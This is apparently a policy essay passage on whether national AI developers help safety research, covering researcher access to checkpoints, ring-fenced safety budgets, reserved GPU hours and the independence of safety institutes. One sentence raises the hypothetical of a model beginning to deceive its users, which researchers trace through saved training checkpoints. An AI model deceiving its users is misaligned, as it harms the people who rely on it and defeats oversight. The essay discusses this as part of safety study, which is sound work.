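People learn how frontier models fail by building them. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. A country with no serious developer has to recruit such people from abroad or persuade them to come home. Abecassis and colleagues argue that many leading researchers are uneasy about secretive companies and would join a public project committed to responsible development. They also think competition for these researchers would push private companies to behave better.

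A national developer could also give researchers fuller access to a model. An outside evaluator usually sees a finished model, for a limited time and on the company's terms, and an ordinary open-weight release provides only the final parameters. A government that owned part of the developer could insist on seeing the training data, copies of the model saved at each stage of training, and the version that existed before engineers trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If a model began deceiving its users, researchers could check the saved copies to find out when the behaviour appeared.

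Abecassis and colleagues think that joint frontier development would turn its members from "rule-takers" into "rule-makers" internationally, because governments listen more to countries that have something to bargain with. Because several governments would share control, each could also object if another wanted to use the model recklessly. A public project would have no shareholders demanding quick profits, so it could delay a release for more testing.

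These benefits depend on what the developer builds. Much safety research does not need a frontier model, and researchers can already use the training data and checkpoints from Switzerland's Apertus. But a national model that lags by a year may not help them study dangers that appear only in the most capable models. For example, a model that cannot find serious software flaws is poorly suited to testing whether safeguards stop people from exploiting them.

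In April 1986, engineers at a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho disabled its automatic shutdown and switched off the cooling pumps, and the reactor safely reduced its own power. The result was impressive but relied on metal fuel and a pool of liquid sodium, so it did little for people living near light-water reactors. Similarly, if a country's citizens mostly use American and Chinese AI models, its safety researchers need to study those models.

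Britain has gained influence over AI safety without a national developer. Its AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the main companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits for the country's new AI biosecurity laboratory. When a peer asked in March 2026 about Britain's part in international AI safety governance, the minister mentioned the institute first (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Good evaluators seem to bring considerable influence, and they cost far less than a frontier model.

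But the companies can withdraw that access, and Washington can stop them from offering it. Supporters of sovereign AI are right that this is a weakness. A national model would be a useful backup for research if foreign developers withdrew access, provided that its sponsor had paid for safety work from the start. Abecassis and colleagues make responsible development one of their project's goals but don't set aside a share of its money or computers for it. Specifying a share would make the commitment more convincing.

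A developer trying to catch up may also do less testing, because every month spent on it adds to the gap. A developer without shareholders faces one less source of pressure, but a minister who has promised a frontier model by a certain date can be just as impatient.

### Protecting the money and the machines

A ring-fenced fund is money that officials may spend only on a stated purpose. Ring-fencing the safety budget would prevent the kind of quiet cut in the example above, because the department could not look there for the £70 million. Britain's present arrangement is weaker. The department publishes the institute's budget several years ahead, but tells readers to treat the figures as a guide.

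Ring-fencing would make it hard for ministers to move the money to something better if the institute did poor work or its task became less important. A fixed term of perhaps five years, with an outside review before renewal, would limit that problem. Ring-fencing also cannot bind the next government. The American regulator's research budget shrank even after Congress had made the regulator independent.

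Even a small share of the national project would be a large sum for safety work. One per cent of the 10,000 GPUs that South Korea plans to buy would be 100 GPUs, costing about 38 billion won, which is more than the science ministry's whole safety and trust budget for 2027. If the institute received its money only while the project continued, its staff would have a reason to defend the project even if it were failing. A fixed sum, or ownership of the 100 GPUs, would give them the same resources without that conflict of interest.

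Reserved computing time works best as a stated number of hours. Britain has promised its institute and its start-up fund "sustained capacity", so officials could double the start-ups' share and still claim to have kept the promise to both. The hours also need a date by which the institute must use or release them, so that GPUs don't sit idle. The guarantee should also cover university safety researchers, who are more at risk of losing computing time than the institute is. It would have to hold even during an emergency project like Leicht's, which would take over public supercomputers from the researchers now using them.

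Independence is the hardest part to protect. In Britain, one department funds both the safety institute and the start-ups. South Korea's science ministry sponsors the frontier programme and oversees the research body that houses the safety institute. Japan's institute sits in an agency under the industry ministry, which is also planning the trillion-parameter model. Shaw was in a similar position when he controlled both the breeder and the research on light-water reactors. Moving a safety institute to another ministry would cost little, but the institute might lose daily contact with the officials who understand AI. If it has to stay, its director should at least be able to publish results and report a budget cut to parliament without permission from the minister who sponsors the national model.
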